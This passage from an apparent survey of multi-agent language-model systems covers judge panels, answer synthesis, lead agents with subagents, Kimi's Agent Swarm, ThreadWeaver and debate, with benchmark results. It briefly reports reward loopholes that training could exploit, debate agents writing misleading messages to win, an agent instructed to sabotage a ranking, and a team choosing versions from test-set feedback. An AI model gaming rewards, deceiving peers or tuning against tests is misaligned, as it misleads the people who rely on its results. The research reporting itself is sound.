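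There is also evidence that models overrate work that resembles their own. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's best model to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. This kind of judge is therefore least useful on the questions that a system is most likely to get wrong.

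A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority verdict made almost no difference. Different models were less alike, but their errors were still correlated. In the paper's model, each judge's verdict depends on a hidden score, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two judges. If each judge is right with probability p, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

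Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. With that value, an unlimited panel of judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. If the judges were independent, the error rate would fall to zero.

A panel can require more approvals than a simple majority if accepting a faulty program does more harm than rejecting a good one. Li and Hai found that setting the required number according to the harm from each type of error cut the expected loss by about 13% compared with majority rule. Also accounting for the measured correlations increased the reduction to 16%.

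### Synthesis

In synthesis, the final model writes its own answer, so it can combine a useful step from one attempt with a correction from another.

Mixture-of-agents, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2024, arranges language models in layers. The models in the first layer answer the question separately. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers, then writes an improved answer. After the last layer, a single model combines that layer's answers into the final reply.

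HeavySkill, the Meituan system described earlier, needs only one layer of attempts and a final step, which its developers call deliberation. Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten open-weight models. They ran the final step four times per problem and averaged the results. The table shows results for five of the models on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style maths problems, with eight attempts each.

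| Model | Average attempt | At least one of eight right | Majority vote | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 83.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 76.8% | 87.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 69.9% | 86.0% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.0% | 82.0% | 69.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 58.9% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Synthesis did at least as well as the average attempt for every model on all four maths and science benchmarks. Its advantage over voting was less consistent. GPT-5 scored 12.5 points higher here with synthesis than with voting, but Claude scored 2.7 points lower.

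Unlike a vote, synthesis can produce the right answer even when only a minority of attempts found it. Wang and colleagues tested this with a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each. Among questions where fewer than half the attempts were right, synthesis gave the right answer to over 500 and a wrong answer to about 1,400. Where more than half were right, it gave a wrong answer to only about 30.

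Writing the final synthesis seems to depend more on careful reading than on the ability to solve the problem alone. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 12.8% on the 2025 AIME by itself, less than the small model, yet its syntheses scored higher than that model's average. Repeating the step up to four times, with the previous round's conclusions added to the input, raised the average score but lowered the chance that at least one final answer was right, possibly because mistakes in one round influenced the next.

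Synthesis helped much less outside maths and science. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it raised Kimi K2's score from 81.2% to 83.7% but changed the other four models' scores by no more than 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, which uses a model to judge open-ended chat replies, all five models scored slightly lower, perhaps because merging several replies removes what made the best one good.

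Synthesis can also produce a right answer that none of the attempts contained, since the final model can solve the problem again. Wang and colleagues write that this potential showed up in nearly half of their trials, but their published results support a much weaker claim. They measured how often at least one of the four final answers was right. That figure exceeded the share of problems solved by at least one original attempt in only three cases, by about three percentage points each. One was Kimi K2 on a set of olympiad problems, with 88.0% against 85.3%. In those three cases, some final answers must have been right where every original attempt was wrong. But running the final step four times gave the model four more chances, so it might have solved some of these problems without seeing the earlier attempts.

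## Splitting a task among subagents under a lead agent

A lead agent divides a problem into parts and gives one to each subagent, whereas in voting, judging and synthesis each agent attempts the whole problem. This suits requests too broad for one agent to finish quickly. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the example of a request for every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A single agent would look up the companies one after another, with a few hundred extra searches to settle ambiguous names, and would need about an hour.

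### One request from plan to answer

Anthropic launched a research feature of this kind in April 2025 and described its workings that June in *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its own context. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the design, the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so an unsaved plan could be lost partway through the task.

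Next, the lead agent writes a brief for each part. Willison published one that Claude Code wrote when he asked it to work on his blog. Claude Code told the subagent to find the code that shows changes between versions of a chapter. It listed four things to look for (page templates, Python code, JavaScript and styling rules), named the folders to search and suggested keywords such as "diff" and "revision".

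The harness then starts the subagents, usually three to five at once in Anthropic's research system. Each one searches, reads and searches again until it has something to report. The lead agent uses a subagent like any other tool, sending a request and receiving text back. In Willison's session, the lead agent waited for the reply. Claude Code can also run subagents in the background while the main agent keeps writing code, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).

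When the subagents report back, the lead agent compares their findings with its plan. If one subagent found nothing on three of its companies, the lead agent can start another subagent with a narrower task. Once the gaps are small enough, the lead agent writes the answer, and a separate citation agent matches its statements to their sources.

### What each agent can see

A subagent typically starts with its brief, some general instructions and a set of tools. Its context doesn't include the user's conversation with the lead agent, the overall plan, or what the other subagents are doing. If the user told the lead agent to leave out retired directors, a subagent gets that instruction only if the lead agent puts it in the brief.

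The separation helps on wide searches because search results take up a lot of context. Suppose each of the 65 companies requires 8,000 tokens of web pages and intermediate work. One agent would accumulate 520,000 tokens, more than two and a half times a 200,000-token context. Five subagents with 13 companies each would accumulate 104,000 tokens apiece. Anthropic guidance quoted in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #105* (2026), a Korean series of notes on the company's blog, says that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. With summaries of that length, the lead agent would read at most 10,000 tokens of reports, leaving most of its context free for the plan and the answer.

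The short reports also make mistakes harder to notice. If a subagent confuses two directors who share a name, its report contains a plausible name but none of the pages that would show the error. The lead agent could check by repeating the search, but it would then be doing the work it had delegated.

### Why tightly connected work suffers

When the parts of a task depend on one another, a subagent needs information that only another subagent has found. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns gives the example of an automated code review in which one subagent checks security and another checks the overall architecture. If the first finds a flaw in how users log in, the second may need to know about it, so the lead agent must recognize that the finding matters and pass it on. Anthropic warns that important details are often lost after several such hand-offs (see the section on reliability).

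Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, objected to multi-agent systems in 2025 on similar grounds. According to LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, Cognition used a few toy examples to show how hard it is to give each subagent the context it needs. Programming involves many decisions that nobody writes into a brief. One subagent might store dates as text while another writes a calendar that expects numbers. Each part would work when tested alone, and the failure would appear only when the lead agent combined them.

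Small edits, changes to a single file and work that needs constant back-and-forth are also poor candidates, according to the Korean notes. For a two-line correction, writing the brief and reading the report can take longer than making the change.

Anthropic advises dividing work by the context each part needs rather than by the type of work. For example, one agent would write both a feature and its tests, because both require the same knowledge of the code. Splitting the work between a programmer and a tester would make two agents learn the same things, and the tests would omit anything the programmer left out of its report.

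### How much Anthropic's research system gained

On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent, so the gain did not come from adding a stronger model.

The figure is relative, and Anthropic gave no underlying scores, so it could describe a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The test was also Anthropic's own, and the successes it reported included board-member searches like the one above. The result provides little evidence about tasks that don't divide as neatly.

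Anthropic also analysed why scores varied on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model were further factors. This suggests that subagents help largely because they let a system use more tokens than one context can hold. If so, a single agent that worked through several contexts in turn might recover much of the gain, though the user would wait longer. Neither the internal test nor the BrowseComp analysis held the number of tokens fixed, so they can't confirm this explanation.

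Anthropic reported, in a passage Willison quoted, that two changes cut research time on complex questions by up to 90%. The lead agent started its subagents together instead of one by one, and each subagent used several tools at once. The comparison is with an earlier version that searched in sequence, so the 90% measures the time saved by running work in parallel, separately from any effect on quality.

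### Later advice: fewer subagents

Anthropic became more cautious as developers copied the design. In January 2026 it published a guide on when to use several agents. According to a summary by the technology blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic argues there that most people don't need them at all. In its April guide to coordination patterns, Anthropic recommends a lead agent with subagents as the usual starting point, but that guide is for developers who have already decided that one agent isn't enough.

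Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) gives the most direct advice, recommending that many companies fold their subagents back into the main agent. It describes firms in which each department builds its own subagent, until the system resembles the company's organisation chart. One firm had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer-facing assistant, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and the hand-offs slowed replies. Cornelißen's German report on the article, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), lists further problems, such as contradictory rules from different teams and tests of each team's part but none of the final result.

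The recommended replacement is one agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. Anthropic calls the packaged instructions "skills". An agent handling a return, for example, would load the rules for returns but not those for invoices. In comparisons across several companies, this arrangement frequently produced better results than subagents or one very large prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. Cornelißen notes that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system. Anthropic doesn't name its customers, however, so outsiders can't examine the comparisons.

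This advice is compatible with the 2025 result. A customer-service agent rarely has to read web pages about 65 companies, and most of its context problem comes from instructions that don't apply to the request. Loading fewer instructions solves that without handing the request to another agent. Anthropic also reports feedback that the model no longer needed much of the structure in such systems, so dividing a task in a way that helped a 2025 model may only slow a newer one.

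Anthropic would still use subagents when a growing context measurably lowers quality, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. It also uses them to check work and to limit what each agent may access.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. This supports keeping the relationship between a lead agent and its subagents simple.

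### Subagents on other models

The lead agent and its subagents can run on different models. Anthropic's research system paired a larger model with smaller ones, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists using faster, cheaper models such as Haiku as one reason to create subagents. A developer can write a description of each subagent, which Claude uses to decide when to delegate to it.

Delegating to a cheaper model works best when the delegated work is easier than the planning. For example, finding every file that mentions a certain function takes many steps but little judgement. However, the stronger lead model receives only the subagent's summary, so if the subagent misreads a source, the lead may be unable to correct the mistake. The lead agent can also learn from a subagent's description what it is for, but this is less informative than a record of how often the subagent succeeds.

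### Training a model to lead

Most of these systems use instructions to tell a general-purpose model when to delegate, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to make that decision. Its open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which a lead agent starts subagents without predefined roles. According to the company's Kimi website, the lead agent can start up to 100 subagents, which make up to 1,500 tool calls in total.

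*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train only the lead agent. The subagents ran on fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the lead agent treated their reports like results from any other tool. The developers kept the subagents fixed because training both at once tends to be unstable, and because the outcome of a task is weak evidence of which agents did well. If ten subagents work on a question and one misreads a page, the final answer may be wrong even though the other nine did well. To save computation, the developers first trained the lead agent with small models as subagents, then with larger ones.

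The training tasks were too large for one agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. They included searching many independent sources, analyzing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but doing so was the practical way to finish the tasks.

For each attempt at a task, the lead agent received the reward

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

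The first term, r_parallel, rewards starting subagents, and the last, r_perf, measures how good the result is. Without r_parallel, training can settle on what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, where the lead agent does everything itself. This happens because an untrained lead agent delegates badly, so working alone scores better at first and the model never delegates enough to get better at it.

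Rewarding the lead agent for starting subagents can cause the opposite problem, where it starts dozens of them without dividing the task sensibly. The middle term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete, but this safeguard is imperfect because trivial subtasks are easy to complete. The developers therefore gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

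They also limited each attempt by its critical steps. At each stage, this measure adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start four subagents and one step to write the answer, and the subagents take 20, 25, 30 and 60 steps. The total is 137 steps, but only 1 + 60 + 1 = 62 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two of 30 steps lowers the critical steps to 32. Adding a sixth subagent with a 10-step job leaves them at 32. Limiting critical steps encourages an even division of the work, and extra subagents help only if they shorten the longest branch. During training, the lead agent's accuracy and its use of parallel subagents rose together.

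### What the swarm added

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. WideSearch tasks require collecting large sets of facts. The WideSearch score, item-level F1, combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the agent found.

| Benchmark | One agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, one agent that clears its context | 74.9% | – |
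| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

A single agent achieved 80% of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp by following a simple rule, which was to discard its accumulated history each time its context filled up. The Kimi Team emphasises the swarm's full gain of 17.8 points, but that is relative to a single agent that scored 60.6% and had no way to deal with a full context. With the rule, the single agent scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm.

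The same problem affects WideSearch, where the single agent had no such rule and Moonshot counted any task that overflowed the agent's context as a failure. Some of the 6.3-point gain may come from avoiding those failures. The gain on Moonshot's own test is large, but Moonshot designed the tasks to reward splitting the work, including reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

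The swarm could also do much more work. On BrowseComp its lead agent had at most 15 steps, but each subagent had up to 100. Critical steps measure how long the user waits and leave out the work of every subagent except the slowest, so they don't show how much computation the extra accuracy took.

The evidence on speed is stronger. As the target score on WideSearch rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's grew from 0.6 to 1.6 times. The swarm needed a third of the single agent's time at the 30% target and less than a quarter at 70%. A single agent has to collect extra items one after another, while a swarm can add subagents to collect them in parallel.

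### Branching inside one chain of reasoning

Kimi's lead agent assigns multi-step searches to subagents. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single chain of reasoning. Researchers at Meta and two Californian universities trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify independent parts of a maths solution and work on them at the same time.

The model reasons normally until it reaches such a point, then writes a short numbered outline with one entry per part. When the outline ends, the harness sends the model one request per entry, all at once. Each request produces a thread, which continues from the shared reasoning but can't see the other threads. When all the threads finish, the harness joins their text in order and the model continues from there. The model can branch again later, but a thread can't branch. Because the harness only sends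 ordinary text requests, the method works with standard software for running models.

Threads avoid some of the drawbacks of subagents. A thread has all the reasoning from before the branch, while a subagent has only a brief. After the threads rejoin, the model can read their full text instead of a summary. But everything must still fit in one context, so threads shorten the wait but don't help with a task too large for one agent.

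Models normally reason in a single sequence, so the first obstacle was a lack of parallel examples to train on. Lian and colleagues started from 53,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5 mark the parts that were independent of each other and lightly rewrite them. Only 959 solutions passed the quality checks. They trained the model on these and had it attempt all 53,000 problems in the new format. They then trained it again on 17,491 attempts with correct answers and valid structure, and finally used reinforcement learning.

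The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus a small bonus for parallel work:

bonus = min(0.5 · η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total

L_total is the number of tokens in the whole solution, and L_longest is the number along its longest path. If a solution has 20,000 tokens and its longest path has 15,000, η is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.125. Wrong answers get no bonus, however short their longest path.

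The bonus has a loophole similar to the one in Kimi's training. If the model adds 10,000 tokens of pointless side threads to that solution, η rises to 0.5 and the bonus reaches its maximum of 0.2, yet the user waits just as long. An experiment by Lian and colleagues shows how the bonus can go wrong. Their training method generates eight solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores. When all eight solutions are correct, their scores differ only by the bonus, and the division makes these small differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

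With the division, the model averaged 30,100 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME, with 18,700 on the longest path, compared with 21,100 and 16,900 without it. The version with the division was more parallel by the measure η, but it took longer and was less accurate (74.8% against 79.9%). The final system leaves the division out.

The table compares that system with the same model after ordinary sequential training on the same problems. The speed-up is the average of the ratios for individual problems.

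| Benchmark | Accuracy, sequential → threads | Tokens on the longest path | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% → 79.9% | 19,400 → 16,900 | 1.14× |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% → 60.5% | 24,600 → 24,000 | 1.03× |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% → 63.5% | 15,200 → 12,800 | 1.21× |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% → 43.7% | 10,600 → 7,300 | 1.53× |
| Average of six benchmarks | 72.2% → 71.9% | 15,100 → 13,200 | 1.22× |

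The aim was to preserve accuracy, which earlier methods of this kind had lost a lot of, and accuracy barely changed. On 50 problems from MATH, four chips working on the threads took an average of 142 seconds, compared with 162 for one chip working in sequence, so four times the hardware gave only a 1.14-fold speed-up.

Amdahl's law explains why more chips wouldn't help much. If a share s of the work must run in order, no number of parallel workers can make the whole more than 1/s times as fast. With s = 0.8, the limit is 1.25. Most steps in a competition solution depend on the one before, although problems vary widely. One Minerva problem ran 3.56 times as fast with threads, while some ran slightly slower. Looking up 65 companies has a far smaller sequential share, which is why Kimi's swarm could save much more time on wide searches than ThreadWeaver does on mathematics.

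## Agents that share findings while they work

Independent agents can spend an hour on an approach that another has already found useless. If they share findings as they work, they can avoid this and build on one another's partial results, but they can also copy one another's mistakes. Researchers first tried the idea in debates, where agents exchange finished answers.

### Debate

In a debate, each agent first answers the question on its own. It then reads the other agents' answers and writes a revised one. After a few such rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote. Suppose three agents answer 18, 18 and 26, and the right answer is 26. A vote without debate returns 18. In a debate, the other two agents might notice their mistake when they read the third agent's reasoning, or the third might switch to 18 because the others agree on it.

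In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues compared several forms of debate with simpler methods and found that debate did not reliably beat a majority vote. Some forms did better after the researchers tuned settings such as how readily the agents agree with one another. A well-tuned debate could beat every other method in the comparison, but good settings were hard to find.

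A later study, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), separated the effect of the discussion from that of the final vote. The vote accounted for nearly all of the improvement, according to the summary in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026).

The agents' instructions may be part of the problem. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined two common kinds of instructions. Agents that had to defend opposing positions wrote misleading messages to win, and agents that had to reach agreement dropped useful objections. Asking the agents to cooperate by sending informative and truthful messages worked better than either, for example at spotting errors.

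Most debate systems also use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, according to *iMAD* (2025), and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. However, most of the evidence concerns one design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers usually let every agent read every other agent's full text and then take a vote. They adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

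### Sharing partial reasoning

Agents can also share intermediate results before they have an answer. The method in *Share More, Search Less*, described in the first section, pools short notes from all the agents and shares them once new findings slow down. Wang and colleagues tested when sharing should start, using 64 parallel attempts by a small Qwen3 model on problems from HMMT, a US maths competition. On the 2024 problems, the attempts averaged 53.1% accuracy when sharing started at once. Accuracy was 58.4% when sharing started after the rate of new findings had fallen to 40% of its initial level, but only 53.9% when it started at 30%. The 2025 problems showed the same pattern, so the benefit depends heavily on when sharing starts.

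*TMAS* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shares findings between rounds instead. In each round, the model writes eight solutions and checks each one eight times. It then summarises the checks and updates two shared lists. The first holds intermediate results that passed the checks, along with mistakes to avoid. The second records the strategies tried so far. In the next round, each attempt has an 80% chance of starting from the previous solutions and the first list. Otherwise it starts from the second list alone and looks for a new strategy.

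TMAS raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, from 64.9% when the model worked alone to 77.2%. But TMAS runs the model 82 times per round (8 solutions, 64 checks, 8 summaries and 2 updates), or 1,640 times over the maximum of 20 rounds.

The effect of sharing is clearer in a test on 50 of the harder problems. A majority vote of 64 attempts scored 24.0%. Repeated checking and revision without shared lists reached 31.1%, an earlier method that also pools experience reached 38.0%, and TMAS reached 40.5%. In a separate comparison partway through the rounds, removing both lists from TMAS lowered its score from 37.8% to 33.2%. TMAS had scored 10.9% in its first round, so most of its improvement came from checking and revising, and less came from the lists.

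Extra agents didn't always help. Sixteen checks per solution gave worse results than eight, and twelve solutions per round were not consistently better than eight. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble combining so much material.

### A shared directory

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley studied agents that share results over hours or days. They started k identical agents on the same task, with no roles and no lead agent. Each agent had its own context and scratch folder, but all of them could use a shared directory containing a log for posting findings, evidence against failed approaches and a list of scores.

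Each agent starts by claiming a numbered folder and declaring an approach that differs from those already claimed. The agents' instructions are to adopt a teammate's approach only when its result is clearly better, and even then to keep at least one variation of their own.

The study compares team@k, the result of k agents that communicate, with best@k, the best result from k agents that don't. Each agent has the same model and resources in both conditions.

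| Task and model | Independent agents | Team | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, 3 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 1.4% | 4.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, 5 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 2.2% | 8.0% | – |
| Packing, 3 hours (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Packing, up to 72 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Digit classifier, 96 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

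In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The percentages are the share of runs that finished every level of a game, averaged over 25 games. Park and colleagues estimate that 13 independent agents would be needed to match the team of three, and 33 to match the team of five. From these estimates, they claim that k communicating agents match 4k independent ones and that the advantage grows with k.

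These ratios depend on very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25, and two of those account for 87% of their lead over five independent agents. On one of the two, LP85, single agents failed in all 64 runs, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

The estimated pool of 33 independent agents never solves LP85 either. It matches the team's average by nearly always solving one game and solving two others about half the time. Single agents solved each of those two games once in 64 runs, and one more success on each would have cut the estimate from 33 agents to 21. The multiplier is therefore only a rough figure, though the team's advantage on LP85 is convincing.

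Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it still fails most of the games, so their result shows how communication helps when a task is very hard for the model.

In the packing task, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill. The three-hour comparison used 60 single agents and 20 teams of three, so both groups had the same total agent-hours. It reports only the best run of each kind, so it doesn't show how a typical team performs.

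The log of the record run shows how the agents combined their ideas. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box.

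The goal of the last task is to write the program with the smallest compressed size that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team of four trailed the independent agents for about the first hour, but its final program was 20% smaller than the best human result. That result may have been easy to beat, since Park and colleagues produced it by compressing an open-source model from 2024. The team also used pass-or-fail results from the test set to choose between versions of its program, which may have slightly inflated the final accuracy of 99.41%.

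### When independent agents do better

Park and colleagues explain the teams' advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task requires m improvements in sequence, and agent i needs time X_ij to find improvement j. The fastest independent agent and the team then finish in

T_best = min_i Σ_j X_ij and T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij

For example, one agent might need one hour for the first improvement and five for the second, while another needs four hours and then two. Working separately, each finishes in six hours. If they share results, the second agent can start from the first agent's improvement after one hour and finish two hours later, so the team needs three hours.

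The model assumes that agents can recognise an improvement as soon as one of them finds it, and that any agent can continue from there. In the model, sharing gives no advantage if the task has only one step (m = 1), because an agent has nothing to share until it has finished.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents working at a command line, is a harder case for teams because the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Single Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 52.5% of the tasks, and teams of two solved 60.7%. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks. Park and colleagues conclude that agents that communicated did no better than independent agents on this benchmark. However, a user who picked one of the two independent results at random would be right only 52.5% of the time, so the team's single result may be more useful.

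Independent agents also do better than teams on small budgets, because teams use some of their effort to coordinate. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents led until each had written about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues also ran a test on two games where teams had done well. When they divided one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than a single agent. When each teammate had a full allowance, the team beat both five independent agents and one agent with five times the moves.

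Agents that coordinate sometimes find more because they search more. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which coordinating agents found more security flaws than independent ones, but also searched more widely and used more tokens. The two groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw in the areas they both searched.

### Ten teams of ten

A developer with many agents can also split them into separate teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use 100 agents: 100 separate agents, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. In each case a scorer kept the best result. They used the 12 tasks and the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, from the section on repeated attempts. Teammates had no assigned roles and could read or post to a shared forum whenever they chose.

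The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. The largest gain was on a formal proof completion task, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

Wang and colleagues tested very large teams of agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents working separately. On the graph classification task, both teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100, so ten was not always the best team size.

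The evidence on very large teams is limited to one or two runs of 100 agents per task. Members of the largest teams also saw only the newest posts and those they had not read in the forum's index, whereas smaller teams saw every post. This may have contributed to the large teams' lower scores.

### A formula for team size

Wang and colleagues extend their formula for the best of several single agents to teams. A budget of B agents forms B/k teams of size k. If team scores are roughly normal with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, the expected best score is about

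μ_k + σ_k √(2 ln(B/k))

Larger teams may have a higher mean score, but the budget then allows fewer teams, which reduces the gain from picking the best one. With a single team of 100 agents, that gain is zero because ln(100/100) = 0, so the expected score is the team's mean.

The table applies this to the graph classification task, using the exact values of a_N from the earlier section instead of the square root.

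| 100 agents used as | Mean | Standard deviation | Best score, predicted | Best score, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The best of ten teams scores higher than the best of 100 separate agents because the teams' mean is 26.9 points higher. Picking the best adds 29.6 points to the separate agents' mean but only 13.1 to the teams'. The teams' best-of-ten score is less certain, since Wang and colleagues ran only ten or eleven teams per task.

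The formula wrongly predicts that teams will lose on three tasks. It predicts a 1.4% loss on inferring underground structure from gravity data, where teams won by 4.6%; a 28.0% loss on placing advertisements, where they won by 0.7%; and a 17.5% loss on designing a beam, where they won by 1.7%. These errors occur because, as described earlier, the formula tends to overestimate the best of many separate agents when scores are far from normally distributed.

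### Stronger models and managers

A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of five Sol runs, Qwen teams scored higher on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues had enough Sol runs to compare. On the formal-proof task, eight teams reached 52.0 and five Sol runs reached 47.9. On graph classification, three teams reached 86.9 and the Sol runs reached 84.6. Wang and colleagues priced the smaller Qwen model by time on their own chips. Pricing it by the token would increase the number of tasks where Qwen teams scored higher from four to six.

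Teams helped less when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Teammates can add little when a single agent already does well. Teams beat separate agents at every budget on three of eight tasks and roughly tied on three. They trailed by about a point on the formal-proof task. On the last task, finding a way to attack a web browser, separate agents led until both methods reached the maximum score.

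In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent that assigned all the work and collected the reports. These managed teams scored below both the forum teams and separate agents on all three tasks in the comparison, at every budget. On a task that involved locating the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for assignments and could learn about one another's findings only through the manager.

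This is compatible with the success of lead agents on wide searches. Subagents in a wide search rarely need one another's findings, but agents improving the same program can use one another's results immediately.

These gains also depend on having a scorer. On most of the tasks, agents could use it during the run to decide which findings to build on, and the system needs it at the end to pick the best team. Without one, the system would have to choose among the ten teams' answers by voting or judging, which have the problems described earlier.

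### Why large teams converge

Agents often copy a teammate's good result quickly. In one nine-agent run on the pollution task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes. Across two of the tasks, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying spreads good ideas, but it can leave many agents making small changes to the same solution. In Park and colleagues' model, k agents that behave like g groups of duplicates make progress no faster than g agents.

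Agents also tend to compromise, even when one of them has better information. In one of Pappu and colleagues' experiments, teams of four older models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One agent on each team, the expert, had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Even when the researchers told the teams which agent was the expert, the teams' rankings had 82% more error than the expert's. In one transcript, the expert opposed moving a heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise.

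On this task and two similar ones, the gap between the team and its expert widened as the team grew from two agents to four and then eight. If every view counts equally, the expert's share of the decision falls from a half to an eighth. Giving views similar weight also limits the damage from a bad member, and teams did almost as well when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking.

Compromise seems to matter less on questions with one definite answer. Pappu and colleagues tested mixed teams of stronger models on five benchmarks and report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% relative to an ideal system that picks the right agent for each question. But the teams scored within two points of their best single member on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on the fifth. They also beat a plain majority vote on all five, so discussion may add more when the agents differ in ability. Each benchmark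 had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Larger groups also gain little variety in their ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics and write proposals. They measured variety with a score that estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set of proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

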